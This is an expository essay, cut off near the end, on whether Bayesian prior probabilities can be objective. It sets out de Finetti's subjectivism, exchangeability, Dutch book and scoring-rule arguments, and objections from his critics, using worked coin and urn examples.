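# Can Prior Probabilities Be Objective? De Finetti's Subjectivism and Its Critics

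## What a prior is and what "objective" could mean

In Bayesian inference, a person assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. Her probability for a hypothesis before she takes the data into account is her prior, and her probability afterwards is her posterior. Statisticians use the method on problems from drug dosing to election polling, and every such analysis needs a prior, which the mathematics does not supply. Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), an Italian mathematician and statistician, held that a prior is always some person's opinion. His opponents think that information, logic or an agreed convention can single out a prior that is better justified than personal opinion.

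Philosophers call the search for rules that priors ought to obey "the problem of the priors," and it remains open. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, tries to work backwards to these rules from the posteriors a person ought to end up with. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, still counts it among the main problems for the Bayesian approach.

### Bayes' theorem

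Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E", is P(H and E) divided by P(E). A line of algebra turns this into Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The posterior equals the prior, P(H), times the likelihood, P(E | H), divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The division only rescales the results so that the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to one.

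The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives an example in which three machines in a factory make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, and 4%, 2% and 4% of their respective output is faulty. An inspector finds a faulty item. Her priors for which machine made it are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Multiplying each prior by that machine's fault rate gives results in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3, so her posteriors are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The inspector assumes that every item was equally likely to reach her, but few people would dispute her priors because they are based on production figures, and most hypotheses have no comparable data to base a prior on.

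### Two people and a coin

Anna and Clara watch a stranger toss a coin ten times, and it lands heads eight times. They have the same information about the coin, and both want a probability for heads on the eleventh toss.

Let θ stand for the coin's bias, a number between 0 (always tails) and 1 (always heads). Anna starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. A given sequence with eight heads and two tails has probability θ⁸(1 − θ)² if the bias is θ, so by Bayes' theorem her posterior is proportional to that expression. Her probability that the next toss lands heads is the average of θ under this posterior, which is 9/12, or 0.75.

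Clara's prior piles up around one half. It has the same effect as if she had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and she simply adds the new tosses to the old: 58 heads in 110, or 0.53. Anna's calculation has the same form, since a flat prior works like one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who tried to build a logic of induction, put both under a single formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. If an outcome has turned up s times in n trials, and there are k possible outcomes, its probability next time is

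(s + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ is a positive number that controls how slowly the evidence takes over from the starting point. With two outcomes, Anna has λ = 2 and Clara has λ = 100.

Before the first toss, both women gave heads a probability of one half. Their priors still differed, because a prior determines not only the probability of the next event but also how much each possible observation will change later probabilities. With many more tosses their answers would converge, but after ten they are far apart, and anyone who has to bet on the eleventh must choose one of their answers or find a third.

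### Coherence

De Finetti measured a person's probability by the price she would put on a bet. If she is equally willing to buy or sell, for $75, a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, her probability for heads is 0.75. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) explains why she must name the price before she knows whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Otherwise she would quote a low price to buy or a high price to sell, and neither would show how likely she thinks heads is.

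Some combinations of these prices guarantee a loss. Suppose Anna priced heads at 0.75 and tails at 0.30. She would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 on heads and $30 for a ticket worth $100 on tails. She would spend $105 and collect $100, losing $5 however the coin lands. If she had priced tails at 0.15 instead, an opponent could buy both tickets from her for $90 and collect $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and a person's probabilities are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against her at her own prices.

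Ramsey and de Finetti connected coherence with the ordinary rules of probability: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability one, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Anyone who breaks one of these rules is open to a Dutch book. Conversely, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone who follows them all.

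The argument is weak as a warning about money, because Anna can decline to bet, and a generous opponent could reverse the tickets and hand her a sure $5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses these objections and settles on a more modest reading, in which the sure loss exposes a fault in how she values her options. She regards each bet as fair, but the bets cannot all be fair together. That reading still relies on idealized assumptions about how belief relates to betting, and under it, being unsure of a difficult logical truth counts as a fault. Few Bayesians dispute the argument's conclusion for simple cases like the coin.

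In fact Anna gives tails 0.25 and Clara gives it 0.47, so both are coherent and no opponent can trap either of them.

### Conditionalization

Under a second rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing more should adopt her old P(H | E) as her new probability for any H. She drops every possibility that E excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, so they keep their old proportions.

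The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule too. Anna's flat prior gives 1/2 to heads on the first toss and 1/3 to heads on the first two, and hence 2/3 to heads on the second toss given heads on the first. Suppose that she nevertheless plans to stay at 1/2 for the second toss whatever happens. An opponent sells her three tickets, each at a price she thinks fair:

- for $40, a ticket that pays $120 if both tosses land heads;
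- for $40, a ticket that pays $80 if the first toss lands tails;
- for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if the first toss lands heads.

She has spent $90, and she loses $10 however the first toss lands. If it lands tails, she collects $80. If it lands heads, she collects $20 and the opponent buys back the $120 ticket at her new price of $60, for the same total of $80.

The opponent must know her plan in advance, so the scheme fails against someone who had no plan and simply found on the day that she thought differently. It also requires that the things she might learn exclude one another and cover every case, as heads and tails do. Lewis's argument therefore counts against planning to depart from one's own conditional probabilities, but it does not prove that nobody may ever depart from them.

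Neither rule determines which probabilities to start with. Paul, a third spectator, is certain that the coin is fair, so conditionalizing on the eight heads leaves his probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5. Rosa, a fourth, is sure that a conjuror has fixed a run of twenty tosses to contain exactly ten heads, in an order she cannot guess. After eight heads in ten tosses, she expects two heads in the next ten and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.2. All four spectators are coherent and have conditionalized correctly on the same tosses, but their probabilities are 0.75, 0.53, 0.5 and 0.2.

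The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the same point with an example in which seeing a hundred black ravens in a row may raise, lower or leave unchanged a person's probability that the next one will be black, depending on her prior. Subjectivists think this is as it should be. They allow any coherent prior and regard it as the opinion of whoever holds it. Objective Bayesians think that a person's information fixes, or nearly fixes, which prior she ought to have, and that Rosa has gone wrong somewhere if she has no evidence of a conjuror.

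### The principle of indifference

The oldest candidate for a further rule goes back to the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827). He defined the probability of an event as the number of cases that favour it divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticised the idea in his 1921 treatise on probability, named it the principle of indifference. Under this principle, possibilities get equal probability if we have no reason to choose between them. For example, a person who knows only that a die has six similar faces gives each face a probability of 1/6.

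Anna's flat prior is the same rule applied to the possible biases of the coin. Laplace derived his rule of succession from that prior: if an event has happened on all of N occasions, the probability that it will happen on the next one is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

Subjectivists accept that a person may give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, but they deny the objective Bayesian's claim that she must. The rule may also be circular. It is hard to say what being "equally undecided" between two cases means other than giving them equal probability, and if that is all it means, the rule only repeats what the person already thinks. The best-known objection is that a problem can often be divided into "equal" cases in several ways that give conflicting answers.

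### Four things people mean by "objective"

Much of the dispute over priors is about what "objective" means. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, collected many of the word's meanings from historians and philosophers of science. They found the confusion bad enough to recommend that statisticians replace both "objective" and "subjective" with more exact terms such as "transparency" and "consensus". Four meanings matter for priors.

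A probability may be objective because it is a feature of the world, in which case it is usually called a chance. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin lands heads 30% of the time but Mary believes it is fair, so the chance of heads is 0.3 and Mary's probability is 0.5. The difference is larger if you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The chance of heads is then 0 or 1, but 1/2 is a natural answer. Frequentists use "probability" to mean chance, which they define as the frequency of an outcome in endless repetitions. De Finetti denied that such probabilities exist. Laplace would have agreed, but for a different reason. He thought that causes determine everything that happens and that probability measures our ignorance of them. Even for people who believe in chances, a prior will seldom be objective in this sense. The stranger's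 coin has whatever bias it has, and unless something like the factory's machines produced it at a known rate, no frequency underlies Anna's prior or Clara's.

Objective Bayesians, by contrast, mean that the information fixes the probability, whoever holds it. Keynes thought that a body of evidence and a hypothesis stand in a logical relation, which a rational person can perceive and which sets the right degree of belief for everyone with that evidence. Carnap looked for this relation in the structure of a formal language, at first hoping to find a unique measure and later settling for the family of rules that λ indexes. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, pursued the same programme as a scientist, and in 1939 looked for priors that do not depend on the units or scale in which one states the problem. Edwin Jaynes, an American physicist, stated the demand most plainly when he said that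 people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He would object to Anna and Clara's disagreement because they know the same things, but not if Clara's hundred tosses were real ones that Anna had missed. Jaynes also conceded, as Gelman and Hennig point out, that nobody had yet worked out how to turn all of a person's information into a prior.

A prior can also be objective in the way a unit of measurement is, because people have agreed on it. If every laboratory uses a flat prior for its coin experiments, two laboratories with the same data will publish the same posterior, and no one has to believe that all biases are equally likely. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo took this view in 1979 when he proposed reference priors. He avoided the word "objective" and thought a convention was desirable, but he admitted that perhaps nobody could prove any one convention uniquely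 correct.

In the fourth sense, a judgement is objective if the person making it has weighed what she knows, explains how she reached her number, and lets others hold her to it. De Finetti, surprisingly for a subjectivist, accepted this kind of objectivity. Dawid and Galavotti (2009), in *De Finetti's Subjectivism, Objective Probability*, argue that he opposed "objectivism", the belief that probabilities exist independently of the people who assess them, but took the objectivity of people's assessments seriously. Dawid, in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, adds that de Finetti thought one forecaster could be better than another and recommended scoring forecasts against outcomes, using a rule under which a forecaster expects her best score when she states her real opinion.

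Two other writers held views close to his. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930 at 26, reached the subjective theory independently at about the same time. He did so while criticizing Keynes, whose logical relations he said he could not perceive. The American statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover a person's probabilities from her preferences among options, provided those preferences are consistent. Both could say that some opinions are better than others without appealing to chances, a uniquely correct prior or a convention. Ramsey suggested judging the habits by which people form their opinions. For example, he thought someone who regularly expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome does best if the strength of her expectation matches the proportion that are.

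## De Finetti's view: every probability is a person's opinion

De Finetti formed his view of probability between 1928 and 1930 and held it for the rest of his life. He thought that every probability, not only a prior, is some person's opinion at some time. This includes a forecast of rain and the one half that nearly everyone gives to heads. In *Bayesianism*, De Finetti (1974) held that a prior differs from a posterior only in when a person holds it and what information she has by then. If he is right, no prior can be objective, unless "objective" means less than his opponents want it to mean.

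### "Probability does not exist"

In 1974 de Finetti wrote a preface for the English edition of his *Theory of Probability* and put his thesis in capitals: PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles quotes the full passage, with annotations by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. De Finetti compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), the cosmic ether, and witches. He still thought the word had meaning. In his view, a coin has a mass and a diameter, and people have opinions about how it will land, but the probability of heads is not a property of the coin.

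In the preface, de Finetti gives the example of someone guessing the digits in a table. If she thinks they are random, she will give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. She will do the same if they are the 2001st to 3000th decimal digits of π and she has not looked them up, although those digits are fixed and anyone with a computer can find them. For de Finetti only her uncertainty matters, and it is the same in both cases, so his view does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. Jeffreys disagreed about such cases. He held that the probability that the 10,000th figure of the number e is a 5 cannot be 0.1, since mathematics already makes the statement either certain or impossible. Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti and asks why a person must take all of mathematics into account here when nobody asks her to take all of physics into account before a coin toss.

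Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces a passage in which de Finetti also criticizes the older definitions of probability. Laplace's followers thought that the symmetry of a die obliges everyone to give its faces equal probability. De Finetti asked which symmetry they meant, and why it should oblige anyone. He thought a symmetry matters when it leads somebody to judge the faces equally probable. He was harsher about Keynes and Carnap, because the symmetries they relied on belong to sentences rather than things. He complained that frequentists group single events together as "trials" of one event and then assume that the trials are equally probable and independent, which already presupposes probability. He wanted a probability for one particular event, such as this ship sinking on its next voyage or this patient recovering.

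The only objective probabilities de Finetti recognised were 0, for the impossible, and 1, for the certain. When two statisticians debated in 1972 whether some probabilities are "more objective" than others, he proposed saying "more or less subjective" instead. He said it makes sense to ask whether a vase is more or less breakable, but not whether it is more or less unbreakable.

### Measuring an opinion

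Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti meant betting prices as a way of measuring opinions that people already have. Many philosophers have instead read him as saying that a probability simply is the price a person puts on a bet. De Finetti did ask for an "operational" definition, one that refers to something an observer could in principle do, an idea he took from physicists such as Einstein. The best evidence for Berkovitz's reading is that de Finetti worried about bets measuring probabilities wrongly, which would be impossible if the price were the probability. A person may value money differently at different stakes, or adjust her price if she suspects that her opponent knows something.

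A person's probability can be inferred from what they would pay to avoid a risk, as well as from their bets. De Finetti repeats a story from the British statistician Dennis Lindley about a chemical engineer who would not put a probability on the failure of his process. Lindley asked him what he would pay for a device that made failure impossible. The engineer laughed at $10,000 but took $1,000 more seriously, and they eventually settled on $750. If a failure would have cost, say, $50,000, he was treating its probability as 1.5%.

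### Exchangeability

Statisticians routinely estimate a coin's unknown probability of heads from the frequency of heads, which poses a problem for de Finetti. If the coin has no such probability, it is unclear what they are estimating, or why anyone's opinion should follow the frequency. De Finetti's answer, his main technical achievement, begins with a person's opinion about the tosses themselves.

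A person regards a series of tosses as exchangeable if the probability she gives any sequence depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. In three tosses, she gives head-head-tail, head-tail-head and tail-head-head the same probability. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had the idea before de Finetti. Exchangeability is a weaker judgement than independence, under which one toss would give her no information about another. Anna regards her tosses as exchangeable but not independent. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, but she gives two heads in a row 1/3 rather than 1/4, because a first head raises her probability for a second.

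De Finetti showed what follows from this one judgement, and the reasoning takes four steps.

1. Suppose a person regards N tosses as exchangeable. Her opinion about them then comes down to her probabilities for getting 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N heads in total, since every order with the same total is equally probable for her.
2. If she learned that the total was R, the tosses would be for her like drawing all the balls, one by one and without putting any back, from an urn of N balls with R marked "heads". So her opinion is a weighted average over such urns, and the weights are her own probabilities for each total.
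3. Now take only the first n tosses, where n is much smaller than N. Removing a few balls from a large urn hardly changes its mixture. If θ is the proportion R/N, a particular sequence with s heads therefore has a probability of about θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ.
4. Let N grow without limit. The approximation becomes exact, and her weights settle into a distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1.

The result is de Finetti's representation theorem. For an endless exchangeable series,

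P(a given sequence with s heads in n tosses) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ)

where the integral is an average over all values of θ, weighted by F.

An objectivist would write down the same formula and say that the tosses are independent, that the coin has a constant but unknown probability θ of landing heads, and that F is a prior for θ. De Finetti derives the formula without assuming an unknown probability. For him, θ stands for the proportion of heads in a very long run, and F is the person's opinion about that proportion. On his view, someone who talks of the coin's "unknown probability" is only saying, in a roundabout way, that the order of the tosses makes no difference to her.

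The theorem also gives a prior a meaning that a person can test against her own judgement. Anna's flat prior for θ is the opinion that, in ten tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so she gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11. Clara's prior, which counts as much as a hundred earlier tosses, gives ten in a row a probability of about 1/680. A person can judge how surprising ten heads would be more easily than she can inspect her feelings about θ, and she can bet on the answer. De Finetti, who followed Lindley in holding that no probability is more basic than another, was willing to work back from such predictions to the prior.

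De Finetti's theorem also explains why a subjectivist should care about frequencies. Dawid points out that a person who regards an endless series as exchangeable must be certain that the gap between her probability for the next outcome and the observed frequency will shrink to zero. Her certainty is itself an opinion and does not guarantee that the gap will shrink. Paul, who is sure that the coin is fair, also meets this condition, because he is sure that the frequency will approach one half. If it did not, he would still ignore the tosses. How far shared data make different priors unimportant for people less certain than Paul is a separate question.

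Wagenmakers admits that the equation seems to him to state the obvious, and he wonders whether it matters mainly to people who are not yet Bayesians. He is partly right, because someone already comfortable with a prior over θ learns no new way to calculate. But she does gain an account of θ that does not require her to believe that chances exist.

### Two urns with one rule

De Finetti's 1974 paper has an example that shows how little the formula requires of the world. Imagine 1,000,001 urns, each with a million balls. The first has no white balls, the second has one, and so on until the last, which has nothing but white. Someone picks an urn at random and draws from it, putting the ball back each time. After n draws, m of them white, the probability that the next ball is white is, to a very close approximation,

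(m + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession for any mixture of successes and failures, and it is also Anna's rule.

The other urn, which the mathematician George Pólya devised, starts with one white ball and one black one. After each draw, the person puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. After n draws, m of them white, the urn contains n + 2 balls, of which m + 1 are white, so the probability of white on the next draw is again (m + 1)/(n + 2).

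The two schemes give the same probabilities for whole sequences as well as for the next ball, so nobody who sees only the colours can tell which urn they come from. In Pólya's urn, white-white-black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. White-black-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so has black-white-white. For the hidden urn, the probability of each sequence is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over a flat distribution, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

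Yet θ is a real quantity only for the urn picked from the million, which has a fixed proportion of white balls that a person could count. Pólya's urn has no fixed proportion, but the formula still lets her reason as if its draws came from an urn with a fixed but unknown composition. That composition would have to be the limit that Pólya's urn approaches after endless draws, by which time it would hold more balls than there are atoms in the world. De Finetti called this θ "mythical" and compared it to some old demographers' explanation of death rates, in which the Fates draw a ball for each of us every year from an urn that holds more black balls as we age.

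A defender of chances could reply that a real coin is more like the hidden urn, since it has a definite shape and balance that somebody could measure. De Finetti could agree that the urn's contents are a fact, but that fact is a proportion and not yet a probability. A person who counts 300,000 white balls in the million gives white a probability of 0.3 only if she also judges that every ball is equally likely to be drawn, and de Finetti would still call that judgement her opinion.

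### Where the formula fails

The theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a finite one. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable, and the probability of drawing the same colour twice is zero. Under the formula, though, that probability is an average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over F. Since θ² + (1 − θ)² is at least 1/2 for every θ, no F can make the average zero.

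This series, however, cannot be made longer. A third draw exchangeable with the other two would have to differ in colour from both, which is impossible because there are only two colours and the first two draws already differ. The same is true of Rosa's series, since she thinks a conjuror has fixed exactly ten heads in twenty tosses. Her opinion is exchangeable, but each head makes her expect fewer heads afterwards, and no mixture of unknown probabilities has that effect.

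The restriction is awkward for de Finetti because, as Dawid notes, he thought that only finite combinations of events are meaningful. He therefore cannot consistently treat an endless series of tosses as a fact about the world, though he can treat it as a convenient and usually good approximation. If a million balls are half white and half black, the probability of drawing two whites without replacement differs from one quarter by less than one part in a million. Someone who would judge a few tosses exchangeable with a great many more can therefore use the formula safely. Rosa cannot, but she can use de Finetti's finite-urn version from step 2, which is always exact.

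### Judging opinions without chances

In passages that Dawid quotes, de Finetti divides every evaluation of probability into an objective component, the known data and facts, and a subjective component, the opinion about unknown facts that a person forms from them. The person has to weigh symmetries, observed frequencies and analogies with other cases. De Finetti denied only that these facts determine a probability without the person's judgment.

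Dawid gives an example of why frequencies alone don't settle a probability. Many students sit many examinations, and we want the probability that Thomas will fail Statistics. Suppose that he failed 20% of his other papers, that half of the other students failed Statistics, and that 30% of all papers ended in failure. All three frequencies are facts, and each could be used as his probability. So could 20 + 50 − 30 = 40%, which assumes that Thomas is a better student than most and Statistics a harder paper. Somebody has to decide which comparison matters. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) argue similarly about criminal trials in *In Defence of Subjectivity*. Critics object that there are no frequency data to support a prior, and the paper replies that this objection rests on an outdated idea of probability.

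De Finetti usually scored forecasts with the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it does not. Dawid illustrates the rule with a quiz scored out of 100. A player who thinks, with probability 0.65, that crystals of common salt are octahedral loses 42.2 points, because they are cubes. She would have lost 25 points at 0.5, whichever answer was right, and the full 100 if she had been certain they were octahedral.

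Honesty pays under this rule because, if a person's real probability is p and she announces q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p. She has no opponent, so she has no reason to shift her answer away from p, as she might in a bet.

The same rule gives an argument for coherence that doesn't need a Dutch book. In Dawid's example, someone gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.4. Her penalty is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if the event happens and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it does not. With 0.7 and 0.3, the penalties would have been 0.18 and 0.98, which are both smaller. For any pair of numbers that breaks the probability rules, some coherent pair has a smaller penalty whether or not the event happens, and no coherent pair can be beaten in this way.

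According to Dawid, de Finetti used the quadratic rule extensively, both in theory and for football. Football is a good test because no symmetry settles the odds and the results come quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a home win 0.5, a draw 0.3 and an away win 0.2. The rule adds up the squared errors, so her penalty is 0.38 for a home win, 0.78 for a draw and 0.98 for an away win. Someone who knows nothing about football and gives each result one third has a penalty of 0.67 every time. If her average penalty over a season is no lower than that, she has learned that her opinions predicted the results no better than equal probabilities did.

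A long record can also show where a forecaster goes wrong. She is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time. Dawid lists fourteen forecasts, in which three of the four events at 0.6 happened, as did both events at 0.5, but fourteen forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. A forecaster should also try to separate events that nearly always happen from events that nearly never do. Someone who forecasts the average rate of rain every day may be well calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

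None of this picks out a prior in advance. Before the eleventh toss, Anna gives heads 0.75 and Clara gives it 0.53. By the formula above, each expects to beat the other by about 0.05 points. Only the results of the tosses can show which of them forecasts better, and one toss is not enough.

### "Anything goes"

Many philosophers think the theory permits too much. Jon Williamson, a defender of objective Bayesianism, complains that it counts a person as perfectly rational if she strongly believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, so long as she strongly disbelieves the opposite. Alan Hájek says that it allows states of mind we would normally call crazy. Jonathan Weisberg imagines a man who is confident that a coin will land heads only because he doubts it will land tails. The man's beliefs are coherent, but nobody would think him more rational for that.

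Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, replies that de Finetti thought coherence was necessary but never said it was enough. A deductive argument can be valid even if it concludes that the moon is made of cheese, and this is not a flaw in logic. De Finetti wanted a logic for uncertain beliefs, and on Elliot's reading, that logic doesn't address which beliefs a person ought to have. Berkovitz instead defends de Finetti by arguing that the theory does demand careful reasoning from all the available information, and that critics have confused what probabilities are with how a person should arrive at them.

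These defences conflict, since Elliot puts good reasoning outside the theory and Berkovitz puts it inside. De Finetti's writings support both. On either reading, he can call the blue-cheese opinion bad and give it a terrible score once somebody has been to the moon, but he has no rule that excludes it beforehand, which is what his critics want. The lack of a rule matters little in this case, because people who know what we know do not believe in the cheese moon. But Anna and Clara are both sensible, and it is much less obvious that a rule should exclude one of their opinions. In a 1951 paper, de Finetti called his position extreme only because it leaves out the restrictions that other theories demand and adds none that they reject. A follower of Laplace or Keynes can therefore keep all his probabilities, provided they are coherent, and give up only the claim that everybody else must share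 them.

Williamson has a subtler argument based on the scoring rules. If de Finetti wants people to minimise their expected penalty, it seems natural to want them to minimise the worst expected penalty they might face. With the quadratic rule and no information about an event, the safest probability to announce is 1/2, because the penalty never exceeds 0.25. In general, the same reasoning favours the most evenly spread opinion that fits the evidence, which is what objective Bayesians recommend. Elliot replies that honest reporting gets a person to state the opinion she has, whereas worst-case caution chooses an opinion for her and needs an extra set of probabilities against which to work out the worst case. De Finetti's theory supplies no such set, so he can accept honest reporting and reject worst-case caution. That seems right, although Williamson remains free to adopt both.

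### Empty or false

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a different objection. He argued that subjectivism is false as a description of how people think, because real people's opinions are often incoherent. As a rule for how they should think, he found it nearly empty, because the Dutch book argument does not constrain their beliefs. A person can decline the losing bets without changing her opinions.

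The first half did not trouble de Finetti. He quoted Lindley, who was pleased by the evidence that people are incoherent because it meant that statisticians had something to teach them. The second half is harder to dismiss. In *Modelling uncertain inference*, Howson (2012) accepts much of Kyburg's case against the Dutch book argument and blames other Bayesians for using it indiscriminately. He then defends a reading that both Ramsey and de Finetti proposed at times, in which the probability rules are a logic. On this reading, incoherent opinions are at fault in the same way as contradictory ones, whether or not anyone offers a bet.

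Howson's reply saves the rules but concedes part of the charge, because a logic does not tell anyone what to believe. Still, the rules require more than Kyburg claimed. A person who judges a series exchangeable and keeps an open mind about its long-run frequency cannot ignore the frequencies she observes, which is a substantial constraint from a very mild opinion. Scoring rules help too, because refusing to bet does not keep a person from being wrong.

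### Belief and the value of money

A more technical difficulty goes to the measurement itself. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 20% probability of drought next year. In a drought he will be poor, and an extra dollar will be worth three times as much to him as in a normal year. A ticket that pays $1 in a drought is then worth more to him than 20 cents. His fair price is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43

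and his price for the opposite ticket is 0.57. The two add up to one, so no opponent can make a Dutch book against him. But another farmer, who is insured against drought and thinks its probability is 43%, would quote the same prices. Nobody can tell from the prices which farmer is which.

Economists call such prices risk-neutral probabilities. Nau and McCardle (1991) treat each one as the product of a probability and a marginal utility, which is the value a person puts on a little extra money in a given situation, and regard the two factors as inseparable. De Finetti knew that money can distort bets. Keeping the stakes small helps when the distortion comes from the size of the stake, but it does not help the farmer, for whom even one dollar is worth more in a drought. Scoring rules do not help him either if he pays the penalties in money.

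Nau thinks de Finetti's slogan is truer than its author intended, because probability as a measure of pure belief, free of any attitude to money, does not exist either. Only the betting prices exist. This does less damage to inference than one might expect, since the prices themselves obey Bayes' theorem. Suppose that a forecaster predicts drought in 80% of the years when one is coming and in 20% of the others, and that she predicts one this year. The farmer's belief that a drought is coming rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If he updates his betting price directly, it rises from 0.43 to 0.75. A belief of 0.5 would give him the same price if dollars were worth three times as much to him in a drought. Nau adds the condition that the farmer must not care about the forecast itself, except as evidence about the weather.

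The result suggests that an observer who knows only a person's bets cannot say exactly what her prior is, and that some apparent differences of opinion may be differences in circumstances. It does not weaken de Finetti's claim that a prior belongs to a person.

### The argument over the slogan

In December 2024, fifty years after the preface, the British statistician David Spiegelhalter defended a version of the slogan in *Nature*, in an essay also available in Scientific American as *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He points out that a temperature forecast can be checked with a thermometer, but there is no instrument for checking a 70% probability of rain. When he asks audiences for the probability of heads, he sometimes uses a coin with two heads, to show them that their "50–50" rested on trusting him. He makes the same point about a large British trial in which dexamethasone, a cheap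 steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators. The published probabilities assumed, for example, that every patient in a group had the same underlying chance of survival, which was not true. The conclusion was still sound, because the effect was strong enough that other assumptions would have led to it too.

Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably does not exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did, because by de Finetti's own theorem someone who judges events exchangeable must reason as if an unknown chance produced them. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that this makes probability a useful fiction. For de Finetti, he says, it was the logic of coherent belief, and nobody who wants to be coherent can opt out of it. Costa's quotation from the preface differs from the published wording, but he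 is right about what de Finetti was denying.

Much of the quarrel comes from using "probability" to mean two things. If it means degrees of belief and the rules they obey, Costa is right that there is no fiction. But it can also mean the chance θ that a coin is supposed to possess, and in that case "as if" is de Finetti's own language. He used the phrase about Pólya's urn, with a footnote citing Hans Vaihinger, a German philosopher best known for a book about useful fictions. Costa (2025) also explains the representation theorem in terms of "as if". Spiegelhalter's argument concerns θ, and the aphorism is misleading only because it drops the distinction between the two meanings.

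Unlike de Finetti, Spiegelhalter allows exceptions to the view that every probability is an opinion. He sets quantum physics aside, and he is willing to speak of "the" probability, in a pseudo-objective sense, for roulette wheels, gases and the shuffling of genes, where complex processes give stable frequencies. De Finetti would have said that nearly everyone has the same opinion about a roulette wheel because they have the same evidence and weigh it in the same way.

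## De Finetti's claim that every method rests on prior opinion

Most statisticians of de Finetti's generation worked without priors. They followed Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests, or Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who judged a procedure by how often it would go wrong in repeated use. Many thought that avoiding priors kept the scientist's opinions out of the results. De Finetti replied, in papers of 1951, 1969 and 1974, that these methods only hid the opinions. His case starts from a point of logic that few dispute. It then relies on a theorem by the mathematician Abraham Wald, and on a contested view of what that theorem means for someone who refuses to state a prior.

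### What past data imply

De Finetti (1970, a reprint of his 1969 paper) held that nothing about the future follows logically from experience, which covers only what has already happened. Anna's ten tosses, eight of them heads, rule out every sequence of eleven tosses that begins differently. Two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and there is no logical reason to favour either. Anna gives heads a probability of 0.75 on the next toss because, before any toss, she thought the sequence ending in heads three times as probable as the other (1/660 against 1/1,980).

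Giving every sequence of tosses the same probability is itself an opinion. Paul holds this opinion, so he learns nothing from the coin.

De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, compared inference without prior opinion to a perpetual-motion machine. He thought his opponents differed only in where they hid the gap in their reasoning. Some misread Neyman's long-run guarantees as statements about the particular case. Others treated events of very small probability as impossible, or put the link between probability and frequency into a definition. Each could see the fault in the others' versions, but he thought the fault lay in their shared aim of inference without prior opinion. His 1974 preface, quoted in the blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part V)*, likens a theory of induction without beliefs to "a theory of elasticity without matter."

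The logical point establishes less than de Finetti wanted. Neyman could say that he only calculated how often a procedure would fail under stated assumptions, which is not inferring the future from the past. De Finetti therefore needed to show that such calculations are not enough for the purposes people use them for.

### The hundredth item

Neyman's guarantee has the form "whatever the unknown facts are, this rule will lead to wrong decisions no more than 5% of the time in the long run." De Finetti accepted that such statements are correct but thought that most people who rely on them want something stronger. In his example, an inspector must accept or reject each item in a long series of items that all happen to be defective. She accepts every hundredth item and rejects the rest, without looking at any of them. She is wrong only 1% of the time, well within the 5% limit, but every item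 she accepts is defective.

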